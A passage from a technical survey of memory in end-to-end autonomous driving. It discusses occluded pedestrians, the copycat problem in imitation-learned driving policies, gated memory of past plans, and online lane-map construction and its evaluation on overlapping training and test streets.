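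| Scenario | Success with no memory | With short-term memory | With short- and long-term memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian between parked cars | 22% | 32% | 63% |
| Left turn past a truck | 26% | 40% | 80% |
| Cars ahead brake for a pedestrian | 28% | 58% | 73% |
| Trucks ahead brake for a red-light runner | 25% | 55% | 70% |

Long-term memory roughly doubled success in the two scenarios where the hazard had been visible earlier. It helped less in the other two, where the best clue is current braking. Removing the component that reasons about other road users cut average success from 71.5% to 29.5%, so memory alone did not solve the task. All the cases were simulated, and the network had trained on others of the same four types.

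The benchmark was still hard for later networks. *ReasonPlan* (2025) compared several of them on DOS without training any on it. UniAD averaged a driving score of 71, VAD 61 and MomAD 57. ReasonPlan's own network, in which a small language model describes the scene and its main risks before planning, averaged 78. Even that network had difficulty with the parked-car scenario. It completed nearly the whole route on average, but infractions multiplied its score by 0.68, close to the 0.6 multiplier for a single collision with another vehicle.

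### People the car has never detected

If a child has been standing behind a van since before the car turned into the street, the driving system has never detected the child. Object permanence cannot help here because the system has no query to carry forward. The car has to allow for the possibility that somebody is there, mainly by slowing down.

Stopping distances show why this has to happen early. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 7 metres from 15 mph. If the child steps out 10 metres ahead, a car at 15 mph can stop and a car at 25 mph can't, however good its detector is. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planning rule in which the car drives for the expected case but always keeps a way to stop if something is just beyond the visible area. In its simulated example, a planner that followed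 this rule could stop in time for a stationary vehicle hidden by a hill crest, while one that checked only visible obstacles could not.

*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this type of case by inserting hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded Waymo traffic. The study controlled when each hazard first became visible and when it would reach the car's path. For each case, a search of up to 1,316 manoeuvres checked whether any would avoid a collision. A case counted as "Anticipatory" if the search found a safe manoeuvre only when the car was allowed to see the hazard earlier than it really could.

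In 61 cases where vehicles hid a pedestrian, a simple program that reacted only to visible traffic collided every time. When the researchers made those vehicles transparent, it collided in 7% of cases. A version that planned around imagined hidden road users collided in 24%, and one that just drove more slowly collided in 12%. With no pedestrian present, the first program typically covered 41 metres in four seconds, compared with 17 metres for the version that planned around hidden road users and 24 metres for the one that just drove more slowly. In these tests, just driving more slowly was both safer and faster than planning around imagined road users.

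Better visibility did not help every planner. The learned planner LatentDriver collided in 74% of the pedestrian cases whether or not the vehicles were transparent, probably because it only receives objects within a fixed area around the car. In a separate set of tests, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed had 56 collisions that disappeared when the vehicles were transparent. In 35 of them, the planner could still have avoided the collision after the hazard came into view. Many crashes that look like failures to anticipate are partly caused by slow or poor reactions, which a longer memory wouldn't fix.

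Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to teach driving networks to slow down near vehicles that could hide a pedestrian. They rebuilt nuScenes streets in 3D, added a vehicle with a pedestrian behind it, and trained existing networks on demonstrations of slowing before reaching the vehicle. In closed-loop simulation, the ReCogDrive network got past safely in 86% of cases, up from 15%. On a test track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy, one retrained version passed safely in 4 of 5 runs, compared with 1 of 5 before training. The version that did best in simulation passed safely in 2 of 5. Most of the improvement came from approaching more slowly. When the dummy appeared, the version that passed safely in 4 runs was typically travelling at 2.9 m/s, and the original at 4.0 m/s.

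### People who turn back or leave

The longer a pedestrian is hidden, the less precisely a driving system can estimate their position from memory. Someone who walks at 1.4 m/s could be anywhere within 1.4 metres of where they were last seen after one second, 4.2 metres after three and 8.4 metres after six. In three seconds, they could walk farther than the width of a typical traffic lane.

Most people who pass out of view keep moving roughly as they were. Papais and colleagues hid parts of recorded paths and fitted a formula to the forecasting errors, aiming to cover nine in ten of them. For a pedestrian walking steadily at 1.4 m/s, the formula allows an error of about 1.4 metres after three seconds, a third of the distance walked. But if the pedestrian turns round as soon as they are hidden, they will be 4.2 metres back when the network predicts they are 4.2 metres ahead, an error of 8.4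 metres. Giving the planner a single predicted position therefore implies more certainty than the forecast has. BeyondSight's labels assume smooth movement, and Papais and colleagues list sudden hidden stops and turns among its limits. Simulated tests can also leave out such movements. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025), pedestrians emerge from behind a parked truck at random times but cross at a constant 1 m/s, so none turns back.

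One alternative is to track many guesses at once. The planner in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) represents a possible pedestrian as a set of weighted guesses about whether someone is there, where they are, and how fast they are moving. When it compares plans, it simulates a small fraction of these guessed pedestrians suddenly moving forward, reversing or stopping. A plan has to work reasonably well in these cases too, which favours a lower speed near the van.

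A car can also make the opposite error and continue to represent a pedestrian who has got into the van or entered a shop, in which case it will brake unnecessarily. The last column of the BeyondSight duration table suggests that such phantoms are common, since 98% of the model's predictions of people hidden for four to six seconds match no real person. Papais and colleagues describe the effect as minor because many stale entries have low confidence and later stages filter them out. That may be right for the plans they measured, but a filter strict enough to remove nearly all the phantoms would probably also remove some of the real people.

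Chen, Huang and Chen's planner has a clearer rule for when to discount its guess that a pedestrian is hidden from view. While the place where the pedestrian might have started is out of view, the planner does not treat seeing no one as evidence that no one is there, and it resets the guess. Once the car can see that the place is empty, the planner gives the guess less weight. This works if the car keeps moving. A car that stops completely for a pedestrian who may not exist might never get the view that would rule them out, so the planner also favours actions that reveal the hidden area, such as creeping forward. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph for 30 metres adds less than two seconds to the trip, while stopping until the doubt disappears could block the street.

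A test that counts only collisions cannot detect needless caution. Luo and colleagues paired each pedestrian scene with an identical one that had no pedestrian. One network, LAW, had no pedestrian collisions before retraining, but it covered only 4% of the expected distance. When the researchers left the empty scenes out of ReCogDrive's training, its collision-free rate in open-loop tests rose from 75% to 94%. Its progress through the empty scenes fell from 67% to 22%, so the higher collision-free rate came from braking whether or not a pedestrian was present.

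### Where someone might appear

A persistent map can store the places from which people tend to appear, such as crossings, driveways and bus stops, though not the pedestrians themselves. Slowing down matters more when a van hides a school entrance than when it hides a blank wall.

Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, did this for vehicles. Their method compares the lanes on a map with the car's field of view to find lane segments it cannot see, then places possible vehicles there at a range of speeds. A generative model simulates how these vehicles might cross the car's path. From many such simulations a smaller network learns to assign a risk score $R_i$ to each point along the road. The planner then adds the cost

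$$C_{\text{risk}} = \sum_i R_i\, v_i^2$$

where $v_i$ is the planned speed at point $i$. Halving the speed cuts the cost at that point to a quarter, so the car slows where the map and the blocked view together suggest danger and keeps its speed elsewhere. Jia and colleagues contrast this with methods that assume a hidden vehicle could do anything physically possible, which tend to make a car too cautious. In tests on recorded Waymo scenes, their planner had a larger safety margin, measured as time to collision, than an earlier method designed for blocked views.

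Their risk scores cover vehicles in lanes. To cover pedestrians, a map would need to include crossings, doorways and stops, and to distinguish a bus stop at 8 a.m. from the same stop at midnight. Even a good map gives only probabilities. It can justify approaching the van at 15 mph, but it cannot show that the pedestrian who walked behind the van three seconds ago is still there.

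## Why longer history can make driving worse

Memory of the scene helped in the simulated occlusion tests, especially when the hazard had been visible earlier. But policies that learn by imitation often drive worse when they receive more history. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists six earlier papers, the oldest from 2006, in which a policy given past observations did worse than one given only the current observation. The usual explanation is the copycat problem, in which the policy learns to repeat its recent motion instead of responding to the scene.

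### A car that never leaves the light

Suppose a recorded car stands at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 10. At two frames per second that makes 80 frames, 60 with the brake on and 20 with the throttle. A policy that receives the car's last action can ignore the camera and repeat that action, and it will be wrong only in the one frame where the driver sets off. A policy that watches the light but misreads it 3% of the time will be wrong in two or three frames, so training favours the policy that copies. At ten frames per second, copying is wrong in only one frame out of 400.

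On the road, the policy chose the last action itself. It brakes for a red light and keeps repeating that action after the light turns green.

This example is adapted from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, in which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the problem. They argue that it arises when the expert's actions change little from moment to moment and the policy can infer past actions from its observations. Removing the speedometer reading does not prevent that inference. Two successive images from a stationary car are nearly identical, so the policy can still infer that the car is standing still.

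The same shortcut can keep a car from braking. In *ChauffeurNet*, a Waymo study, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) explain that a network may learn from the car's recent positions to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. When such a network is driving, nothing makes the car start to slow, so it runs the sign.

This fault does not show up in ordinary tests on recorded driving. Wen and colleagues point out that policies with more history predict the expert's actions better, even on recordings held out from training, and do worse only when they have to act. The held-out recordings contain the same long runs of unchanged action, so copying the previous action works there too. This also helps explain why networks with no camera input could match the best open-loop scores on nuScenes.

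Wen and colleagues measured copying directly by training policies to control six simulated robots and then trying to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error for the imitating policy was one-eighth of that for the expert. Under one policy, a running robot sometimes never left its starting position. Policies that received two observations still beat those that received one in five of the six tasks, but copying removed much of the benefit of the extra history.

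A car that will not move off may have a different fault. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the "inertia problem", in which a policy learns to link low speed with not accelerating and so tends to get stuck. The driving network in *TransFuser* (2022) also got stuck, even though it uses input from only the current moment and does not receive the car's speed. Adding a controller rule that makes a stuck car edge forward increased the share of each route it completed, with about the same rate of infractions. One possible cause of getting stuck is that the training data may contain many more frames of cars waiting than of cars setting off.

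### Early remedies

Bansal and colleagues gave their planner top-down drawings of the street, with one second of history for traffic lights and other road users and eight seconds for the car's own positions. In half of the training examples, they deleted all but the car's current position, so the network had to predict the driver's slowing from other cues, such as the stop sign in the drawing. They also left out stretches in which the car stood still for a long time, so fewer examples trained the network to stay stopped.

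In simulation, the finished network behaved correctly in all 20 scenes where the team compared its driving with and without the stop sign. But every version they tested used the random deletion, so the experiments do not show how much the deletion contributed. It was not enough alone, since a network with the deletion and no other improvement hit a parked car in about half of the scenes designed to test passing one. The finished network, which was also trained with artificially disturbed paths and penalties for collisions, hit the car in 10% of them, although its open-loop error was higher.

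The car's own motion could be deleted because it was a separate input. When Wen and colleagues applied the same idea to their robots' past observations, it did worse than leaving the history intact in five of the six tasks, because the previous action was mixed in with the rest of the observations. Camera video has the same problem, since the car's motion shows in how the whole picture shifts.

Their remedy trains a second network to predict the previous action from the policy network's internal features, and trains the policy to make that prediction fail. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs, because the next action is usually the same. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, so the policy has to remove only what the previous action would add to that. On a two-legged walking robot, a policy with one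 observation earned a reward of 363, and one with two observations earned 592. The remedy raised this to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. On the hopping robot, one version of the method predicted the expert's actions with about ten times the error of ordinary imitation but earned more than twice the reward.

The method produced no significant gain when the robots worked from images, which is the case that matters for cars. DAgger did better on several of the robots. In DAgger, the learner acts, and an expert then labels what it should have done in the situations it reached. For a driving policy, that would add examples in which the car is stopped at a green light and should go. DAgger needs an expert who can label a thousand or more such situations, which is easier in a simulator than on a street.

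A later remedy, the keyframe method, gives extra weight in training to the moments when the expert's action changes, such as the one frame in 80 that copying gets wrong. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) train the part of the network that receives the history to predict the change in action instead of the action itself. They report that this outperformed earlier remedies in the CARLA driving simulator.

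Other teams left history out. TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, uses three cameras and lidar and plans from the current moment alone. Its published Bench2Drive score of 84.21 is strong, which suggests that a car can drive many of the benchmark's short routes without memory.

A simple way to check for copying is to give the planner a false speed. *CausalVAD* (2026) set the car's reported speed to zero or to 100 metres per second and left the images unchanged. A planner that follows the false speed has learned to rely more on the car's own motion than on the road.

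### One past plan: StableDrive

Recent planners that remember their own earlier plans face a related danger. A plan to keep waiting, made half a second before the light changed, is out of date as soon as it changes. StableDrive, the planner in *Not All History Helps*, limits how far such a plan can influence the next one:

$$\tilde q_t = q_t + r_t\,\alpha\,\Phi\big(\sigma(s_{t-1})\,\hat q_{t-1},\; q_t\big)$$

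$q_t$ is the new planning query for one candidate path, and $\hat q_{t-1}$ is the query for the same candidate half a second earlier. The planner gave that old candidate a score $s_{t-1}$, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a weight between 0 and 1, so an old plan that scored low counts for less. $\Phi$ is a small network that reads the old query, then the new one, and computes a correction. The learned number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. It starts at 0.001, so the planner hardly uses its memory at the start of training. $r_t$ is 1 if the stored plan comes from the frame just before, and 0 otherwise.

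StableDrive's predecessor, MomAD, divided a fixed total of attention among the old plans, so it could give one more weight than another but could not reduce the weight of all of them at once. In StableDrive, $\Phi$ can learn to let almost nothing from memory through.

The paper compares versions that store one, two and four past plans. The figures are averages over planning horizons of one to six seconds on nuScenes, in open loop:

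| Past plans stored | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Change between successive plans (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Using one past plan gives the best result on all three measures, but using four is better than using two on two of them, so the results do not simply worsen with length. The differences are also small. At six seconds, the collision rate is 1.78% with one past plan and 2.10% with four, a difference of about twenty plans across the roughly 6,000 labelled moments in the validation set.

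The comparison has no version with zero past plans, so it cannot show whether memory helped. Even the version with one past plan can carry traces of older plans, because StableDrive stores each query after memory has altered it. But training does not send error signals back through that chain of stored queries, so the network is not directly trained to retain information for long.

The last column is also hard to interpret, because a low figure could come from steady judgement or from copying. A car that plans to stand still at every step, for example, changes its plan by zero metres.

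To examine the moments when an old plan is most likely to mislead, the StableDrive team selected 16 nuScenes scenes with 189 scored moments of stopping, restarting, or sustained acceleration or braking. MomAD, which the team had retrained for the comparison, had an average collision rate of 0.85% on the full validation set and 3.08% on these moments. The gated memory alone reduced the rate on these moments to about 2.0%. A second version, also trained to predict when the car would brake, cruise or accelerate over the next six seconds, had a rate of about 2.1%. StableDrive itself, a single network whose weights are the average of those two versions' weights, had a rate of 1.49%. With 189 moments, the difference in collisions between MomAD and StableDrive at the six-second horizon is only two or three plans.

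On the full set, the gated memory alone lowered the average collision rate from 0.85% to 0.70% but slightly raised the L2 error, from 1.26 to 1.31 metres. This fits the idea that the memory mainly suppresses bad old plans and does little to bring the planned path closer to the recorded driver's.

### Which plans to trust: MomADv2

MomADv2 stores several past plans and ignores any that fail its checks on the route command, the frame sequence and the stored query. Song and colleagues then compute a gate that sets the influence of the memory as a whole:

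$$r = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{K_0}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k,\; 1\right)\times \sigma\!\left(\frac{d_0-\min_k d_k}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the plan from $k$ steps ago passes those checks and 0 otherwise. The first factor lowers the gate when fewer than $K_0$ plans pass. The second depends on $d_k$, the distance between an old path and the new candidate. If even the closest old path is farther away than about $d_0$, this factor falls towards zero, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply. The planner also caps the size of any correction memory makes to a new query.

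At the red light, the command is "straight" before and after the light turns green, so the command check lets every old "stay here" plan through. The distance gate can still block these plans if the candidate that the planner draws from the current images already moves off. If the candidate also stays put, it matches the old plans, the gate opens fully, and memory reinforces the mistake. The command check is more useful when the route changes.

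Song and colleagues tested the parts one at a time on nuScenes. Each row keeps the rest of the planner the same:

| Use of past plans | Average collision rate, 1–6 s (%) | Rate at 6 s (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 2.18 |
| All past plans, unchecked | 1.01 | 2.35 |
| Same command only | 0.89 | 2.19 |
| Also unbroken sequence | 0.83 | 2.12 |
| Also matched to the closest old path | 0.79 | 2.07 |
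| Full method | 0.76 | 2.03 |

Unchecked memory was worse than no memory, and the full method was better than both. The command check alone was barely better than no memory, and most of the gain came from the later checks.

StableDrive's main result is an average collision rate of 0.76% over six seconds, 15.6% lower than MomAD's published 0.90%. When the StableDrive team retrained MomAD, its rate was 0.85%, which would make the reduction about 10%.

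On NAVSIM, the planner did best with four past plans, with a PDM score of 89.9, compared with 88.2 for one plan and 87.7 for eight. The best length in the other paper was one, which suggests that it depends on the planner and the test.

The closed-loop evidence for MomADv2 is weaker. On Bench2Drive, it had a driving score of 52.32 and a success rate of 24%, compared with 47.91 and 18% for MomAD. But MomADv2 also adds a component that adjusts the finished path, and the Bench2Drive comparison does not separate its effect from that of the memory. In the NAVSIM tests, memory raised the score from 84.0 to 86.9, and the path adjustment raised it to 89.9.

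### Forgetting parts of the scene

A gate can also act on features of the street. In *Selective Temporal Fusion using Recurrent Attention for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Winje, Wintel and colleagues added a memory of the top-down grid to TransFuser++ and trained it on two-second sequences. In ordinary attention the weights must add up to one, so each part of the current grid has to take something from the past even if nothing there is useful. The team added a vector of zeros to the stored features. Attention to this vector retrieves nothing, so the network can ignore the past.

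In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, the team's copy of TransFuser++ scored 82.71 without memory, 81.47 with it, and 83.69 with memory and the empty entry. The original TransFuser++ scored higher than all three, at 84.21. Its 1.5-point lead over the copy without memory is as large as most of the effects under study, so the overall scores are weak evidence. Scores for individual scenario types changed more. Emergency braking rose from 76% to 83% and giving way from 40% to 50%, while overtaking fell from 48% to 43%.

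The empty entry received about 50% to 80% of the attention, with less in dense moving traffic and more on an open road. In one scene, the car waited for an oncoming vehicle, and attention to the empty entry peaked as that vehicle passed.

The new network also sometimes stayed still after coming to a full stop, which the original never did. Winje and colleagues suspect a form of the copycat problem, because the network paid steady attention to the car's own speed. The empty entry lets a network forget, but the network can still remember the wrong information.

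### Old plans and old observations

StableDrive and MomADv2 both store planning queries, which describe what the car intended to do. An old plan contains the errors of the network that made it, and it becomes outdated when traffic changes. A correct observation of a fixed object doesn't become outdated in this way. If a car correctly read a 25 mph school-zone sign two minutes ago, that reading is still correct after a traffic light turns green. The harm measured in these papers comes from reusing old intentions, so it is no reason to think that a long memory of the road would cause the same harm.

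Their tests could not have shown a benefit from such a memory either, because the scenes are too short and every stored plan is at most a few seconds old. Most of the comparisons are also open-loop.

Results look better when researchers test memory of the scene in situations that need it, as Shao and colleagues did in their closed-loop occlusion tests. In *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight*, Chen, Jia and Zhong (2026) gave a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, a structured summary of the scene at two successive moments. Its accuracy on questions about how traffic was moving rose by 24.2 points. The test involved no driving, and two moments are a very short history, but the gain came from observations of other road users.

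### Training a policy to use a longer history

One way to break the copying habit is to let the policy act during training and penalise it for standing still. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) combines imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from rewards for its own actions. The reward at each step includes the distance gained towards the goal minus 0.1, so a stationary car loses 0.1 every step, and reaching the goal earns 10. Imitation alone penalises waiting very little, because a car that waits too long is wrong in very few frames.

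They also built a test that a planner cannot pass by copying its past motion. From one second of recorded driving, they generated several possible goals, such as turning left, turning right or changing lanes. Because the history is the same for every goal, a planner that only extends its past motion will miss most of them. The combined method drove more safely and adapted to the new goals better than imitation alone.

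Researchers have tried longer histories in robot arms and similar machines, whose tasks may take many steps. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) trains the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones. The 2020 remedy did nearly the opposite by hiding the previous action. The reasoning is that newer policies may lose the link between what they did earlier and what they should do next, and that recalling past actions restores it. The method trains in stages to save computer memory. When the robot acts, the policy proposes several sequences and can check each one by comparing the past actions in it with those the robot took.

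*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) tested the prediction of past actions in isolation and found little benefit. With well-chosen settings, a policy with a long history matched one with a short history when training data was scarce and did no worse when data was plentiful, but the results showed no gain from the longer history.

*BPP* (2026) reports that predicting past actions helps only under certain task conditions. It argues that, besides copying its past actions, a policy can learn to rely on any of the many accidental patterns in a long sequence of images. Its method therefore gives the policy a few meaningful past frames instead of the whole sequence. In a school zone, the useful frame would be the one showing the sign. A policy that received only that frame and the current images would have little of its own motion to copy, but some part of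 the system would have to recognise, as the car passed the sign, that it would matter later.

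## Drawing the map live from the sensors

A driving network also has to know the layout of the road, and online mapping draws that layout live from the sensors. Most research systems draw lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings, each as an ordered list of points on the ground. A planner can use these points directly to keep the car at a distance from them.

The map usually covers an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide, centred on the car, so it ends 30 metres ahead. At 25 mph the car travels that distance in 2.7 seconds.

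Researchers score these maps with mAP, matching predicted lines to true ones by Chamfer distance, the average gap between the points of one line and the nearest points of the other. The matching thresholds are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, which is generous. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so if it trusted a divider drawn 1.2 metres out of place, it could end up in the next lane. That divider would still count as correct at the 1.5-metre threshold.

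### From camera images to lane lines

*PredMapNet* (Lang, Savaliya et al., 2026) is a recent network of this kind from Lehigh University and the Honda Research Institute. At each frame, it converts the images from all the car's cameras into a grid of bird's-eye-view features. It also has 100 queries, each a candidate for one map element. Each query first marks the part of the grid that it may represent, whereas queries in most earlier networks started from values unrelated to the scene. Over several layers, the query reads only the cells it marked in the layer before, narrowing down to a single divider or kerb. This step also produces a mask, a top-down drawing of that one element.

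A decoder then turns each query into 20 points, one of the three classes and a confidence score. The points are about 3 metres apart on a divider that runs the full length of the area. The network keeps new elements that score above 0.4 and passes their queries to the next frame, so the same query keeps representing the same divider. A query that has been passed on must score at least 0.5 to be kept.

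PredMapNet also stores each element's mask and updates it at every frame:

$$M_i^{t} = (1-\beta)\,M_i^{t-1} + \beta\, s_i^{t}\, m_i^{t}$$

$M_i^t$ is the stored mask of element $i$ at time $t$, $m_i^t$ is the mask drawn from the current frame, and $s_i^t$ is the network's confidence in $m_i^t$. $\beta$, which is between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new masks replace old ones. Before each update, the network shifts the stored mask to account for the car's movement. To find the divider again, it uses the current grid only where the stored mask is strong.

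A separate component estimates where each lane line will be in the next frame. The lines don't move, but from the car's viewpoint they shift towards it as it drives, and the component learns this shift from each line's positions in recent frames.

The stored mask shows the network where to look, but the features come from the current images. If a bus now covers the divider, those features describe the side of the bus. The network's confidence in the line will probably fall, and once it is below 0.5 the network deletes both the query and the mask. After the bus has gone, the network has to find the divider again from scratch. SparseDrive lost pedestrians behind vans for the same reason.

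PredMapNet continues a line of work on memory for live maps. Early networks drew the map separately for each frame. StreamMapNet (2024) carried one memory from frame to frame. MapTracker (2024) kept two, one of the grid and one of the lines, and followed each line with its own query. Lang and colleagues built PredMapNet on MapTracker's code, and it scored only slightly higher. On nuScenes, with the original division into training and test drives, PredMapNet scored 76.9 mAP, MapTracker 76.1 and StreamMapNet 63.4. Starting from a baseline of 74.7, the stored masks added 0.4 points and the position forecast 0.9. PredMapNet runs at 10.1 frames per second and MapTracker at 10.9.

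Here too, adding past frames helps only up to a point. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) replaced the bird's-eye-view grid with 1,200 learned vectors that gather information directly from the images. The network scored 30.1 mAP with one frame, 32.9 with two, 35.3 with four and 33.7 with six. Frames were half a second apart, so the best setting, four frames, reached back 1.5 seconds.

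### Where the live map runs out

Accuracy falls steeply with distance. A lane line 10 centimetres wide and 60 metres away is only about two pixels wide in a nuScenes front-camera image, and many networks halve the image before they process it. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SATMapTR*, measured the widely used camera-only network MapTRv2 over longer areas, and Zheng and colleagues compared other networks at two lengths:

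| Network | 60 m long (30 m ahead) | 100 m long (50 m ahead) | 120 m long (60 m ahead) | 240 m long (120 m ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2 | 61.5 | – | 32.2 | 11.5 |
| MapTracker | 40.3 | 36.2 | – | – |
| MapLightning | 45.8 | 42.1 | – | – |

The MapTRv2 row uses the original division of nuScenes, which inflates scores, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Each score is an average over the whole area, including the easy part next to the car, so accuracy at the far edge must be lower. Networks lose accuracy at different rates, with MapTracker losing about a tenth of its score between 60 and 100 metres and StreamMapNet about a third.

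A map that ends 30 metres ahead is long enough for stopping from 25 mph, which takes about 16 metres, but too short for a driver who must move left before a lane split. Gomez, Jaenal and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Vectorized Maps Beyond Vehicle View*, say live maps don't reach far enough for safe planning and train a network to extend the drawn map past its edge. The extension is a plausible guess based on typical roads, so it can't show that a particular left lane becomes turn-only.

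Bad weather and low light also make live maps less accurate. Huang and colleagues simulated these conditions on the 120-metre area, where MapTRv2 scored 32.2 in normal conditions. Its score fell to 29.4 in fog, 13.8 in low light and 1.4 in snow, which is close to having no map.

Traffic hides lane markings and kerbs from the sensors. When a passing car blocks a line only briefly, recent frames can fill the gap. *Unveiling the Hidden* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2024) processed short video clips instead of single frames and reported a 10.7% gain in mean average precision on heavily blocked scenes. Recent frames don't help when a row of parked vans hides the kerb for the whole approach. *MapATM* (2026) used the paths of other vehicles as evidence, since traffic mostly follows lanes. This raised average precision for lane dividers by 4.6 points but did not improve it for road boundaries, and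 accuracy still fell slightly for elements completely out of sight.

Adding other viewpoints is another way to find out how much a single one misses. *OptiMVMap* (2026), a method for building maps after the drive, improved a MapTRv2 baseline from 37.7 to 49.8 mAP by choosing other vehicles with a better view, such as one that can see past a wall, and cleaning up the combined features. Simply merging the views reached only 39.5, so most of the gain came from choosing the views and cleaning up the features.

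Memory can also spread bad input. The network in *ReSMap* (2026) combines camera and satellite images. When the researchers cut off most of the camera input, the version without temporal memory did better than the version with it, because damaged camera features had passed into the stored grid.

Large junctions pose a different problem because they often have no painted lines to detect. Between the stop line and the far side, drivers follow a path set only by convention. *PseudoMapTrainer* (2025) describes lane centrelines as "imaginary lines" and notes that deriving them from the painted lines on either side becomes ambiguous at intersections. HD maps solve this by treating each path through an intersection as its own lane, as *Is Endpoint Matching All You Need for Lane Topology Reasoning?* (2026) explains. Other networks predict which lanes connect, but their scores largely depend on how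 well they detect the lanes.

The usual mAP score measures none of this. A network could draw every divider, kerb and crossing perfectly and still not determine whether the second lane from the left may turn left, which the car needs to know at an unfamiliar junction with six approaches.

### Driving on a live map: MP3

Casas, Sadat and Urtasun (2021), from Uber's self-driving group and the University of Toronto, built *MP3*, an early system that combined live mapping with driving. They wanted a car to drive without an HD map, or to have a fallback if the map was out of date or localisation failed. Their network receives one second of lidar data and a command such as "turn left", with a rough distance to the turn. Like other "mapless" systems, MP3 still needs an ordinary road map to choose the route, and it assumes that a separate camera system reads the traffic lights.

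MP3 does not draw lines. For each patch of ground in an area of 140 by 80 metres, it estimates:

- how likely the patch is to be drivable road;
- how likely it is to be part of an intersection;
- how far away the nearest lane centre is that the car may legally reach, and which way that lane runs.

MP3 keeps its map as probabilities because a network that draws lines has to drop lanes below some confidence threshold, which leaves the planner with no information about them. It also estimates which patches of ground other road users occupy now and will occupy over the next five seconds. MP3's planner takes possible paths from a library of recorded human driving, scores each one against these map and occupancy estimates, and picks the best. One term in the score multiplies the car's speed by the uncertainty about the lane, so the car slows where its map is doubtful.

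The researchers ran 164 difficult 18-second scenarios in a closed-loop lidar simulator. A run succeeded if the car hit nobody, stayed on the road and the route, and kept out of oncoming traffic. MP3 succeeded in 74% of runs and the best alternative in 23%. MP3 travelled 218 metres on average before a failure of any kind, compared with 75 metres for the best alternative. The training and test streets did not overlap, which was unusual at the time. But the main comparison had no version of MP3 with a stored HD map, so it does not show how much performance MP3 lost by driving without one.

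MP3 drove without an HD map, but the correct lanes and routes used to train it came from one. Most online mapping networks also learn by copying HD maps.

Later planners moved from lidar to cameras, and many stopped drawing a map. UniAD still has one component for live mapping and another for occupied space, much like MP3. DrivoR (2026) condenses the camera images from a single moment into 64 tokens and plans from those. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) reports Bench2Drive driving scores of 45.8 for UniAD, 61.0 for DrivoR and 85.9 for SimLingo, a camera-only network that also learns from language. LEAD, a planner that receives the simulator's true state instead of images, reaches 97.0. The difference between SimLingo and LEAD is a rough measure of how much driving could still improve with better perception, including of the road layout. These scores can't be compared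 with MP3's, which come from another simulator.

### A map in the weights

Test scores for online mapping are only meaningful if the network has not already learned the test streets. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured how much the training and evaluation locations overlap in the two most used datasets. In nuScenes, 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples were within 5 metres of a place in the training data. In Argoverse 2, collected in six US cities, the shares were 45% and 42%. The datasets' makers had divided the drives by time, which is reasonable for detecting cars because they differ on each drive. But kerbs stay the same, and nuScenes covers only about 5 square kilometres, so its drives often return to the same streets.

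A network can exploit this by recognising a building or a sign and reproducing the map that went with it in training. Lilja and colleagues show a test scene in which MapTR, a network that uses images from a single moment, correctly drew a road edge that no camera could see and a lane divider behind trucks and barriers. When trained on other streets instead, the same network drew neither.

They then split both datasets so that training and test streets were separate but still in the same cities. MapTRv2's mAP fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. In cities absent from the training data, it averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

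New streets are harder for any learned system, so a drop in score alone does not prove memorisation. Stronger evidence comes from training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, which raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original division but by at most 0.7 on separate streets. The extra frames taught the network a lot about the streets in those drives and almost nothing about roads in general.

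Current scores show the same pattern. The percentages in the table are the share of validation samples within 5 metres of a training sample:

| Network | nuScenes, 79% overlap | nuScenes, 2.1% overlap | nuScenes, 0.9% overlap | Argoverse 2, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2 | 61.5 | – | 26.7 | 53.1 |
| StreamMapNet | 63.4 | 33.5 | 26.1 | 50.7 |
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 40.3 | 27.5 | 52.7 |
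| PredMapNet | 76.9 | 42.1 | – | – |
| MapLightning | 77.7 | 45.8 | 35.3 | 63.3 |

MapTRv2's score on the original division varies with the training set-up, so it is lower here than in Lilja and colleagues' runs. Zheng and colleagues retrained the older networks for the 0.9% column. MapTracker beat MapTRv2 by 14.6 points on the original division but by 0.8 on nearly separate streets. Much of the apparent progress from better memory of the drive and from longer training probably came from networks better memorising the places they were trained on.

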